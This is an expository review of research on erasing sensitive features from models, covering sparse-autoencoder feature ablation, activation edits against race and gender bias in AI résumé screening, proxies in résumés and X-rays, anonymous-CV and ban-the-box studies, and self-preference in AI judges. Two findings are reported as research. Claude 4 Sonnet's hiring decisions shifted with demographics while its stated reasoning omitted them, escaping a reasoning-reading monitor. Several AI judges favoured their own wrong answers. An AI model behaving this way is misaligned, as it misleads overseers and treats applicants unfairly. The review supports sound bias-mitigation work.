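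Their method, SHIFT, uses a sparse autoencoder to express the model's activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. A person can often work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most. Marks and colleagues estimated which features most affected the classifier's decisions and found 67. They inspected each one and set to zero the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote female-associated language. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The underlying model, Pythia-70M, is tiny by current standards.

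| Classifier | Correct on profession | Matches gender | Correct for worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased biographies | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Switched off, then retrained on the biased biographies | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender 50% of the time. SHIFT comes close to this without any labels that separate gender from profession. Retraining on the biased data helped, which is surprising given what refitting did in the LEACE experiment. Gender perfectly predicts the label in the biased data, so retraining would favor using gender if the classifier could still detect it easily. The hand-picked edit seems to have left little gender information for the classifier to use, at least for these two professions.

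The method's results are more mixed on larger models. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma-2. They compared SHIFT with other methods, including concept bottleneck probing, which classifies a biography by how closely its representation matches various concepts.

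| Method | 2B: profession | 2B: worst group | 9B: profession | 9B: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.1% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 91.5% |

On both models, SHIFT alone lowered the match with gender to about 52%. This removed most of the classifier's reliance on gender, but too little remained to identify professions well. Retraining fixed that, though a simpler method did almost as well on the smaller model and slightly better for the worst-served group on the larger one. Yin and colleagues also cut the time needed to select the features on the larger model from fifteen minutes to under two, but a person still has to read them.

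That reading is a bottleneck, and it is unclear whether an AI can take it over. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) gave the job to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After they adjusted the instructions using 60 hand-labelled examples, its agreement with the human labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It tended to miss real connections.

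The autoencoder may also lack a feature for what the designer wants to remove. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites an earlier finding that an autoencoder may need a billion features to reliably capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens (word fragments). The paper instead specialises existing autoencoders, using text similar to a handful of biographies. When used in SHIFT, the specialised versions raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 12.5%. This suggests that a general-purpose autoencoder had missed relevant features even for gender, a common concept. A stylistic habit peculiar to one AI model would be much harder to find.

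### Résumés and a realistic employer

Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran the most thorough test on a practical decision in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked AI models to decide which applicants for IT jobs should get an interview. They used real résumés and changed only the name and pronouns, so any difference in interview rates between Black and white or male and female versions had to come from those changes.

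They also gave the models four different instructions not to discriminate. The shortest was a reminder of the law, and another was an explicit warning against both favouring and penalising historically disadvantaged groups. In a simple set-up like those in earlier research, the instructions kept the gaps close to zero.

Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include: the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Sometimes they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, despite the same anti-bias instructions. For Mistral Small 24B, an open model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11 when the employer was Meta. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All the gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The researchers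 suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was the cause, but deleting it made little difference.

The pattern was hard to predict. When the three commercial models had to write a short explanation before answering, the gap disappeared, but it came back when the job was also highly selective. The explanations did not reveal the gap. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet reached opposite decisions on 63 résumés depending on the demographic signals, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed this.

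To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' activations. They took made-up decision scenarios, unrelated to the résumés, and recorded the average activations for Black- and white-associated versions at every layer. The difference between those averages, rescaled and set to length 1, gives a race direction $u$. They did the same for gender. Let $b$ be the point midway between the two groups' averages along $u$. As the model reads a résumé, the edit replaces each activation vector $v$ with

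$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u$$

The term $\langle v,u\rangle$ measures how far $v$ lies along the race direction. If white-associated text averages 3 on that measure and Black-associated text averages −1, the edit sets every case to 1. The second step of Pope and Sydnor's remedy also gives every case the same value. Karvonen and Marks first tried setting the component to zero, but that left some models unable to give a valid answer.

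The edit requires access to a model's activations, so the tests used four open models. It reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below 1. This was a large improvement over the instructions, even though the erased directions came from artificial examples that looked nothing like the test.

The side effects varied. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mistral Small lost 0.1 points, Gemma-2 27B lost 0.5, Gemma-3 27B lost 1.1 and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. In the simple setting, the share of candidates each model accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, and Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to the correction of the bias, but that probably doesn't explain all of Gemma-3 12B's 13.5-point rise. If half the candidates trail by 12 points, bringing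 them level raises the average by only 6, and closing a gender gap of the same size would add at most another 6. The edit may also have made the model generally more lenient. This would matter little for a judge that only ranks answers, but a monitor with a fixed threshold could flag too few cases or too many.

### A college instead of a name

Names are easy to redact, so the more important test of an edit inside the overseer is whether it also works on proxies. Karvonen and Marks took anonymised résumés and added one line saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly white (Georgetown or Emory). They chose colleges of broadly similar standing, with one of each kind in Washington and one of each kind in Atlanta.

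With Meta as the employer, the models favoured the applicants from Howard and Morehouse. Ordinary anonymisation would not have prevented this, because a college is a legitimate part of a résumé. The edit largely removed the gap. In another experiment, names signalled race and General Motors was hiring selectively. Across the two experiments, the gaps reached 7.6 points before the edit and were typically below 2.5 points after it.

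The researchers derived the race direction from names, not colleges, but removing it also removed most of the effect of the colleges. This is the best evidence that different clues feed one internal estimate. Unlike redaction, the edit did not require anyone to think of colleges in advance.

Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also signals prestige, region and academic focus, so they cannot prove that the models were responding to race. They regard the success of the race edit as their strongest evidence. It would be more convincing if they also showed that removing a random direction of the same size left the college gap intact, the kind of control Belrose and colleagues ran in their work on parts of speech. Membership of a Howard alumni network is also about as obvious a proxy for race as one could choose, and the same direction may or may not capture fainter clues, such as dialect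 or a choice of hobbies. Results may also differ for features like authorship, which a model may not represent as a single direction. Anyone who wants to steer an AI judge away from favouring its own answers has to find such a direction first.

### Later layers and later training

After a feature is erased at one layer, later layers can still rebuild it from any nonlinear traces that remain. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT one layer at a time, the model's predictions barely got worse for layers before the eighth of its twelve, and got worse by the most at the eleventh. They take this to mean that BERT mainly uses the information in its late layers. The result would also fit with later layers rebuilding the information after an early erasure.

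Karvonen and Marks erase the feature at every layer. But an edit to one layer changes the activations in all later layers, so directions measured on the original model may no longer be the right ones to erase. Belrose and colleagues therefore work through the model in order. They fit the eraser to the first layer, apply it, run the edited activations through to the next layer, and fit a new eraser there.

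Erasing a feature at every layer can also hurt a model's performance if the model relies on that feature. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech this way from LLaMA and Pythia models and measured how well they predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. For the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, the score rose from 0.62 to 1.96. Removing random directions instead left it at 0.62, so the damage came from losing grammar and whatever else lay along the erased directions. An older erasure method raised the score to 3.16, worse than a baseline that ignores context and uses only the frequency of each word fragment. Length or authorship is probably less central to a judge's work than grammar is to a language model, but a designer can't know how much erasing it would hurt performance without measuring.

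Further training on biased labels can undo an erasure, just as it can undo a redaction. This happened quickly in the refitted profession classifier, even though only the last step of the model changed. Belrose and colleagues warn that if developers train the whole network with an eraser in place, the network might learn to encode the feature in a nonlinear form that the eraser can't detect. It is safer to train the overseer first, then erase the feature and leave the weights unchanged. Each time developers update the reward model with new preference data, they would need to find the direction again and repeat the tests.

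## How much survives redaction in hiring and medicine

Designers need elaborate remedies only if a model can still infer a feature after ordinary redaction and its verdicts depend on that feature. Tests on résumés have measured both conditions for language models, while research on medical images has mostly measured the first. Trials with human employers suggest that hiding a fact can do harm even when nobody infers it.

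### Résumés without names

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested what language models can learn from a résumé without a name. They collected 100 job descriptions in Singapore across 20 occupations, from nurse to fund manager, and left out any that asked for a particular language or ethnicity. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one résumé for each job, with a few realistic weaknesses so that scores could rise as well as fall.

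The researchers then made 40 more versions of each résumé by adding only four lines at the end, for languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The lines suggested a man or a woman from one of four ethnic groups, which the paper calls Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian. Each of the eight combinations had five versions. One Chinese male version lists English and Mandarin, a robotics club, volunteering at an electronics repair workshop, and building PCs. One Malay female version lists English and Malay, Malay dance, teaching dance to children, and performing at weddings. With the originals, this made 4,100 résumés.

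Models guessed the candidates' ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 and their gender with scores of 0.911 to 0.980. F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and both wrong and missed identifications lower it. Thirty-two professionals in Singapore could also identify ethnicity. In 160 judgements, they never mistook one ethnicity for another, though they said six times that they couldn't tell.

To find out which lines mattered, the researchers removed them in a fixed order, with hobbies first and languages last. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.130 on ethnicity with none of the lines and about 0.97 or more with the languages alone. Removing the other three lines first made almost no difference. The languages are therefore enough to reveal ethnicity, but deleting only them may not hide it. The researchers never tested the other lines without the languages, and some of those lines would probably reveal ethnicity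 too, because they mention volunteering at a mosque or helping with the procession at Thaipusam, a Tamil Hindu festival.

Gender was harder to guess, and the models needed several lines to do it well:

| Lines on the résumé | Gemini 2.5 Flash, gender F1 | Gemini 3 Flash, gender F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.472 |
| Languages | 0.246 | 0.474 |
| Languages and activities | 0.579 | 0.774 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.676 | 0.861 |
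| All four | 0.911 | 0.980 |

Weak proxies add up here as they did in the earlier arithmetic. A designer who deleted only the hobbies would still leave Gemini 3 Flash at 0.861. Because the lines were added in a fixed order, it is hard to say which matters most. Activities produce the biggest jump for the newer model, but they were also the first informative line it was given, and hobbies might have produced as big a jump in that position.

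The newer model also scored higher when given the same partial information. Some of its lead may come from being more willing to guess, since models could answer "Unsure" and it scored higher even when given no lines.

### How far the verdicts followed

Tan and colleagues gave the résumés to 18 language models in two hiring tests. In one, the model chose between a résumé with the added lines and the plain version for the same job, or declared a tie. In the other, it scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group's résumés reached the top score for the job. Averaged over the models, the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated of the eight groups ranged from 6.3 to 7.2 percentage points, depending on the test and on whether the model had to explain its answer.

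The measured gap is far smaller than the models could have produced. If a model can tell men's résumés from women's about 98% of the time, the total variation distance between the two sets is at least 0.96, so a model that discriminated as much as possible could have produced a gap of 96 points. The measured gap is also between the two most extreme of eight groups, so it overstates the difference between a typical pair.

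A gap of this size can still matter to applicants. In the scoring test, résumés reached the top score only about 30% of the time on average, so a 6-point gap is about a fifth of a group's chance of making the shortlist. The gap also varied widely between models, averaging 3 points across all the tests for Llama 4 Maverick and 12 for Gemma 3 12B.

The models ranked the groups in a broadly similar order. Chinese and Caucasian candidates tended to rank above Malay and Indian ones, and Chinese men usually came first. Agreement between the models' rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.73, where 0 means the rankings have nothing in common and 1 means they are identical. Averaging several models' outputs would therefore not cancel out the bias. The direction of the bias is hard to predict from other research, though, since the models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured Black candidates and women.

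Adding the sentence "Identical candidates should receive identical scores" to the scoring prompt narrowed the average gap only slightly for four of the smaller models, from 6.7 points to 6.1. Asking for a short explanation narrowed the gap for about half of the models and widened it for the rest.

All of this assumes that the added lines have nothing to do with the job. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a robotics club may suggest technical interest, but answer that the four ethnic groups ranked in much the same order in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations. This answer is weaker for gender, because Chinese men came first for 15 of the 18 models in mixed occupations but for only 4 in female-dominated ones. The models may have been matching either hobbies or gender to jobs.

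The researchers also ran a cleaner test in which the résumés differed from the plain version only in the languages listed. The Chinese version did best with all four models, and the gap between the best and worst languages ranged from 0.8 points for Mistral Small to 13.3 for GPT-5 mini. Hobbies can't explain this gap, but the test doesn't show that the models were reacting to ethnicity. Part of the gap may reflect Mandarin's value as a skill, since about three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese and an employer could reasonably think that Mandarin helps with customers even when the advertisement doesn't ask for it.

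The recovery figures have a different weakness, which is that the researchers chose stereotypical lines, and most real applicants' interests are less revealing. The researchers present the experiment as a test of how vulnerable the models are, not an estimate of how much discrimination occurs.

### Race in medical images

A designer can find and delete lines in a résumé, but a medical image may have no equivalent part to remove. In 2022, radiologists widely believed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained image models to do it, using patients' self-reported race. When they trained a model on one collection of chest X-rays and tested it on another, it identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. Models could also identify race from chest CT scans, mammograms and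 X-rays of the neck and hand.

The researchers couldn't find the clue the image models were using. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. The image models still worked when the researchers removed the brightest parts of the picture, where bone shows up, and they usually did almost as well with one-ninth of an image as with the whole.

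Degrading the X-rays made race much harder to detect only when the damage was severe. The models' AUC for predicting race stayed above 0.95 when images were shrunk to 160 by 160 pixels. Adding noise lowered it to 0.74–0.80, and blurring lowered it to 0.64–0.72. After one kind of filtering, the models could still recognise race even though the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray. Redaction that hid race would leave little useful information for a doctor or a diagnostic model.

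By the formula that links AUC to total variation distance, an AUC of 0.97 would allow two groups' diagnosis rates to differ by at least 75 percentage points, but it doesn't show that they do. Gichoya and colleagues say their work did not establish any new disparities between races, but they write, citing earlier studies, that models appear to use their ability to recognise race in ways that lead to different health outcomes. One of those studies found that chest X-ray models more often wrongly classed Black and female patients as healthy. Those models could have treated patients differently because they recognised their race, but biased diagnoses in the training data or differences in how the disease appears could produce the same pattern of errors even if the models made no use of race.

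The small gap between men and women in Ceccon and colleagues' X-ray models is a reason to be cautious about that step, though it doesn't settle the question for race.

Gichoya and colleagues recommend that medical datasets include patients' race where possible, so that auditors can compare error rates between groups. If nobody can remove information about race from a medical image, deleting race from the patient's record mainly stops people from checking what the model does with that information.

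### When the hidden fact was an excuse

France passed a law in 2006 that required employers to remove names and addresses from job applications, but never enforced it. In 2009 the government decided to try a voluntary programme through the public employment service, according to *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated the programme by randomly assigning each firm that volunteered to receive either anonymous or ordinary résumés.

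Anonymity made firms less likely to interview and hire minority candidates, a group that includes people of foreign origin and people from deprived areas. *Anonymous CVs don't work*, a newspaper report on the results in The Connexion, gives the figures for interviews.

| Candidates | Chance of an interview, ordinary résumé | Chance of an interview, anonymous résumé |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 1 in 10 (10%) | 1 in 22 (4.5%) |
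| Others | 1 in 8 (12.5%) | 1 in 6 (16.7%) |

The gap grew from 2.5 percentage points to about 12. But anonymity reduced some other kinds of favouritism, such as men favouring men and young recruiters favouring young candidates.

Behaghel and colleagues offer two compatible explanations. The first is that firms chose whether to join the trial. An employer that wanted to avoid minority candidates had little reason to volunteer, so the firms that joined had probably been treating those candidates comparatively well. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what compulsory anonymity would do at the firms that discriminate most.

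The second is that recruiters had given bad signals less weight when they knew a candidate's background. Minority applicants in the trial more often had gaps in their work history. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* suggests that some firms overlooked these gaps when they could see who the applicant was, but could not put them in context on an anonymous résumé. Recruiters may also have made allowances for mistakes in French when they saw a foreign name.

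Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a recruiter takes 20 points off most applicants for a year out of work, but only 5 off minority applicants, because discrimination may have kept them out of a job. Suppose also that minority applicants make up 30% of those with such a gap. A recruiter who can't tell the groups apart, and who wants to be right on average, will take off

$$0.3 \times 5 + 0.7 \times 20 = 15.5$$

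points from everyone with a gap. Minority applicants with a gap now lose another 10.5 points, and other applicants with a gap get 4.5 back. The recruiter has no prejudice against anyone and applies the same rule to every résumé.

Proxies would help minority applicants here, whereas critics of redaction usually worry that proxies will harm them. If the recruiter could infer an applicant's background from the languages on the résumé, they would make the allowance again. Minority applicants therefore lose more when the redaction works better. Kusner and colleagues' insurer made a similar mistake when it treated a red car the same way for every driver, although the colour meant something different in each group.

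Whether the French result counts as a harm depends on whether the allowance was fair. If a gap in a minority applicant's history really is a weaker sign of how well they would do the job, the anonymous résumé led employers to misjudge them. If employers just preferred minority candidates, anonymity removed that preference, as it is meant to. The trial measured interviews and hires, which can't distinguish between these explanations. The government dropped the policy in 2015.

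An AI judge could lose context in the same way. Suppose a designer hides everything about the user so that the judge can't reward answers that flatter the user. An answer written in simple words for a ten-year-old may then look shallow, and the judge would mark it down even though the simple words suit the reader.

### When a guess replaces the hidden fact

Many American job application forms used to include a box for applicants to tick if they had a criminal conviction. "Ban the box" laws make employers wait until later in the hiring process to ask. Supporters hoped this would help Black men in particular, because they are more likely to have a record. But the name on the form often suggests the applicant's race, so an employer who wants to avoid people with records can still use race to guess who has one.

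Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested this by sending about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the laws took effect. The researchers varied whether the applicant's name was distinctively Black or white and whether he had a felony conviction. Some companies had never asked about criminal records, so the laws didn't affect their forms. The researchers used these companies to account for other changes over the same period.

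Employers that asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without one. Before laws banned the question from job applications, white applicants to these companies received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. After the companies removed the question, white applicants received 43% more.

The racial gap in callbacks could widen because employers call fewer Black applicants with clean records, or because they call more white applicants with criminal records. Agan and Starr's 2016 draft, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, found some support for both. *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"* (Doleac and Hansen, 2018) summarises the later results, in which white men with records gained the most, as if employers assumed that no white applicant had one. Black men with records also gained, but Black men without records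 lost.

Agan and Starr think that employers overestimated how much conviction rates differ by race. A rough calculation with figures from the draft supports them. A felony record lowered an applicant's chance of a callback by 5.2 percentage points. The draft cites an estimate that 25% of Black Americans have a felony conviction, compared with 6% of everyone else, a difference of 19 points. An employer who knew those rates and marked applicants down in proportion to the risk would call Black applicants about 1 point less often than white ones, since 0.19 × 5.2 is about 1. The laws widened the callback gap by about 4 points, which would be justified only if conviction rates differed by about 77 points.

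The real difference among young men applying for entry-level jobs may well be larger than 19 points, but it can't be close to 77. False beliefs may not explain all of the excess, because an employer who calls only the few most promising applicants can turn a small difference in perceived risk into a large difference in callbacks.

The employers' guess was also crude. The fictitious applicants differed in whether they had finished high school or passed an equivalency test, and in whether they had spent a year out of work. Either difference might have hinted at a criminal record, but neither significantly affected callbacks.

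It is less clear that the laws reduced employment among Black men. Doleac and Hansen used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey, to compare places that adopted the laws at different times between 2004 and 2014. They found that the laws lowered employment among Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points. Two later studies cast doubt on this finding. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025) corrected errors in how the laws were coded and found a similar effect in the same survey, but no significant effect in the much larger American Community Survey. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the period to 2019 and found no significant effect overall. They traced the earlier drop mainly to laws that covered only state government jobs, which seem too few to have caused it, and suggest the drop may be spurious.

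These results are compatible with the callback experiment. Kaestner and Wang point out that the laws are hard to enforce, citing a finding that 21% of businesses around Minneapolis still had the question on their forms in 2016. An applicant turned down by one company can also find work at another, so rejections need not change how many people are employed. There is good evidence that employers guess when they lose access to records, but only weak evidence that the guessing lowered Black men's employment across the country.

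Data from one employer may show the same kind of substitution. Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, followed applicants through the stages of hiring before and after two such policies. They say their results could be explained if the employer began to rely more on criteria correlated with a criminal record.

Giving employers more information can have the opposite effect. Doleac and Hansen describe a study by Wozniak which found that Black employment rose by 7% to 30% when employers required drug tests, apparently because applicants who didn't use drugs could now prove it. Many people had expected the tests to hurt Black applicants.

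In principle, employers have no reason to guess an applicant's ethnicity, but they did have a reason to guess about criminal records, because they cared about the answer. An AI overseer is in the latter position when designers hide something it has learned to reward. Suppose they hide the test results for a piece of code so that a judge will assess only its readability. If the judge has learned to reward code that works, it may guess whether the code works from how polished it looks, and favour a model that writes tidy but broken programs. Showing the judge the test results and telling it to score readability separately might work better, though designers would have to measure whether the results still affected the readability score.

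## Hiding authorship from AI judges

Developers often use one AI model both to write answers and to judge them. For example, a model may rank a group of models that includes itself for a benchmark, or choose the best of its own drafts when revising. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers over others that are just as good or better. The obvious remedy is to hide who wrote each answer, but a judge may still recognise its own writing.

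Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that judges favour their own text partly because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model pairs of summaries without saying who wrote them. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 training examples, accuracy rose above 90%, and the better a version was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

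### Removing the name

Haverals and Martin found, by swapping author labels, that a label alone can bias a judge. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, measured this with a task that involves no writing style. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7. Some selections were labeled "your own selection" and others "another language model". All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own, by 0.43 points on average, and the effect was the same whether or not the label was true.

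Even without labels, a simple classifier identified the model that had made the selections 50.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing. But the judges showed no overall self-preference once Chae and colleagues adjusted for selection quality and each judge's strictness. As with gender in the chest X-rays, authorship could be recovered but had little effect on the average verdict.

Judges varied widely around that average, so some may still have favoured their own selections while others marked theirs down. The first version of the analysis showed a self-preference of 0.18 points, which disappeared when the researchers excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. Ordinary answers also contain far more clues to their authorship than a list of story ingredients does.

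### Disguising the style

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether disguising an answer's style reduces self-preference. They used multiple-choice questions about long passages, so that they could check every verdict against a known answer. The experiment worked as follows:

1. Five models each chose an option for every question and gave a reason. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.
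2. The researchers kept only pairs in which one model was right and the other wrong.
3. Each model judged pairs that included its own answer, without author labels. It saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded verdicts that changed with the order.
4. In a separate prompt, the judge said which of the two answers it thought it had written.

The researchers focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong, because a vote for itself is then always a mistake. The three larger models were better judges overall, but their accuracy fell much further in these cases. DeepSeek-V3 judged its own answers better than other models' answers 73% of the time, when the true figure was 66%. Across nearly 6,700 cases where the judge was wrong, the correlation between recognising an answer and preferring it was 0.63.

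Mahbub and Feng then had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The five judges recognised their answers less often, and they more often chose the rival's correct answer. The same happened with four additional judges:

| Judge | Chose the rival's correct answer | After the edit | Recognised its own answer | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
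| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The first two columns cover only cases where the judge's own answer was wrong. Even after the edit, three of the four judges chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Mistral's verdicts improved by almost seven points while its recognition of its own answers fell by only about one, so a change in judges' stated ability to spot their own work probably doesn't fully explain the improvement.

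Mahbub and Feng checked whether the edit worked simply by making the judge's answer worse. They showed the same pairs to judges that had written neither answer, and the edit changed those judges' preferences much less. They also hired 30 people to compare 500 answers before and after editing, with five people rating each pair, and found no detectable difference in quality.

A disguise can also lead a judge to reject its own answer when that answer is right. When those cases are included, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges. It rose most for Llama 3.1 8B, by 5.4 points, but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, which had some of the strongest self-preference. The method changes only the judge's own answer, so whoever applies it has to know which answer the judge wrote. Mahbub and Feng didn't test editing both answers.

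They found a similar effect with code. Two Llama models judged their own faulty programs against correct ones from six other models. A separate model rewrote the faulty programs in a different style, and the researchers discarded any rewrite that produced different output. Judging accuracy rose in eight of the twelve pairings and fell in none. It rose most, from 23% to 55%, when Llama 3.3 70B judged its programs against GPT-3.5's. Recognition didn't fall in that pairing, though the percentages imply only about 22 cases.

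### When only the content differs

Changing two words helps, but removing every difference in style backfired. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, keeping its meaning, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Recognition and self-preference both went up. They conclude that, with no stylistic differences left, the judge was simply choosing the answer it agreed with.

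The set-up makes this almost inevitable. One answer in each pair is right and the other is wrong, so the two always give different options. A judge that works through the question again will usually reach the same conclusion as before, so it can recognize its own answer by the option, even when the paraphrase hides the style.

Mahbub and Feng also separated style from agreement by pairing the rival's option with a reason written by the judge, and the judge's option with a reason written by the rival. The three larger models then chose the rival's correct option more often than before, so their own way of arguing still influenced them. The two smaller models became more likely to choose their original wrong option once it came with the rival's reasoning.

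This limits how much a designer can hide from the judge. An answer's conclusion, like the alleged offence in a redacted police report, helps reveal what the designer wants to hide, but the judge needs it. Mahbub and Feng say that eliminating self-preference completely would mean separating the judge's decisions from its beliefs about what is correct, which they consider impossible. They suggest trying to stop judges from relying too heavily on those beliefs.

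A weakness of the paraphrasing result is that Mahbub and Feng report their quality checks for the synonym edits, but a full paraphrase changes much more of the text. When a judge paraphrases an answer it would reject, it may also make the argument less convincing, which would increase self-preference for a different reason.

### Favouritism or honest error

A judge that shares an answer's mistake may vote for that answer whoever wrote it, which is poor judging rather than favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that earlier studies confused this kind of error with favouritism. Those studies looked at cases where the judge had answered wrongly, so they selected questions that the judge found hard and on which it was likely to misjudge anyone's answer.

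Their correction is called the evaluator-quality baseline. For each question that the judge got wrong, they find another model that also got it wrong and use its answer as a stand-in. Let $s(a, b)$ be the probability that the judge votes for answer $a$ over answer $b$. The self-preference on that question is

$$\Delta = s(\text{own wrong answer}, \text{rival}) - s(\text{stand-in's wrong answer}, \text{rival})$$

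The rival's answer is the same in both terms. If the judge is merely confused by the question, the two probabilities should be about equal. The table shows how this changes the results for some of the judges. The middle column is the first column minus the last.

| Judge and task | Vote for its own worse answer | Vote for another model's worse answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, reading | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |
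| Llama 3.1 8B, reading | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout, reading | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to 37,448 comparisons from replications of four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Mahbub and Feng. Only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On average, 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline.

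That average is a poor guide to any one judge. Llama 3.3 70B kept more than a third of its apparent bias on general knowledge, and larger models tended to keep more than smaller ones. On Mahbub and Feng's reading questions, the two small models lost their apparent bias entirely, while Llama 4 Scout kept some. Roytburg and colleagues didn't retest DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 4 Maverick as judges, although Mahbub and Feng had found harmful self-preference in both.

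The baseline also depends on the stand-in's answer being about as bad as the judge's. That assumption is fairly safe for multiple-choice questions, and the results held when the researchers used only stand-ins that had given the same wrong answer as the judge. It is less safe for summaries, where two texts can both be worse than a third without being equally bad. The stand-ins for GPT-4 included newer models such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, which may have written better summaries. GPT-4's large negative score is therefore weak evidence that it is biased against its own summaries.

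The same argument weakens one of Mahbub and Feng's controls. A judge evaluating its own wrong answer always faces a question it got wrong, but a judge that wrote neither answer may have got the question right. That judge would probably be more certain, and swapping in two synonyms would be less likely to change its verdict. Some of the difference between the two kinds of judge may therefore reflect uncertainty rather than recognition.

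Self-preference survives some strict controls in newer models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether programs would pass particular tests, and could check the answers by running the programs. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to approve its own failing code as the failing code of unrelated models. Because GPT-5 writes good code, its mistakes may be harder to spot, so the researchers also compared it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on tests that both models' programs had failed. GPT-5 was still more than five times as likely to approve its own. It was the most accurate of the twelve judges, at 97%, so these ratios come from a small number of errors. Most of the other judges had ratios below 2.

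Some AI judges favour other models' answers over their own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers to everyday requests that two other AI judges had scored as almost equally good. They measured how often each of 20 models chose its own answer regardless of the order in which the answers were shown, and subtracted how often it chose a comparable answer from another model. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time, against 43% for a comparable answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, against 42%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had slightly favoured its own code in the experiments by Pombal and colleagues, so a designer can't assume that a judge's bias will be the same across tasks.

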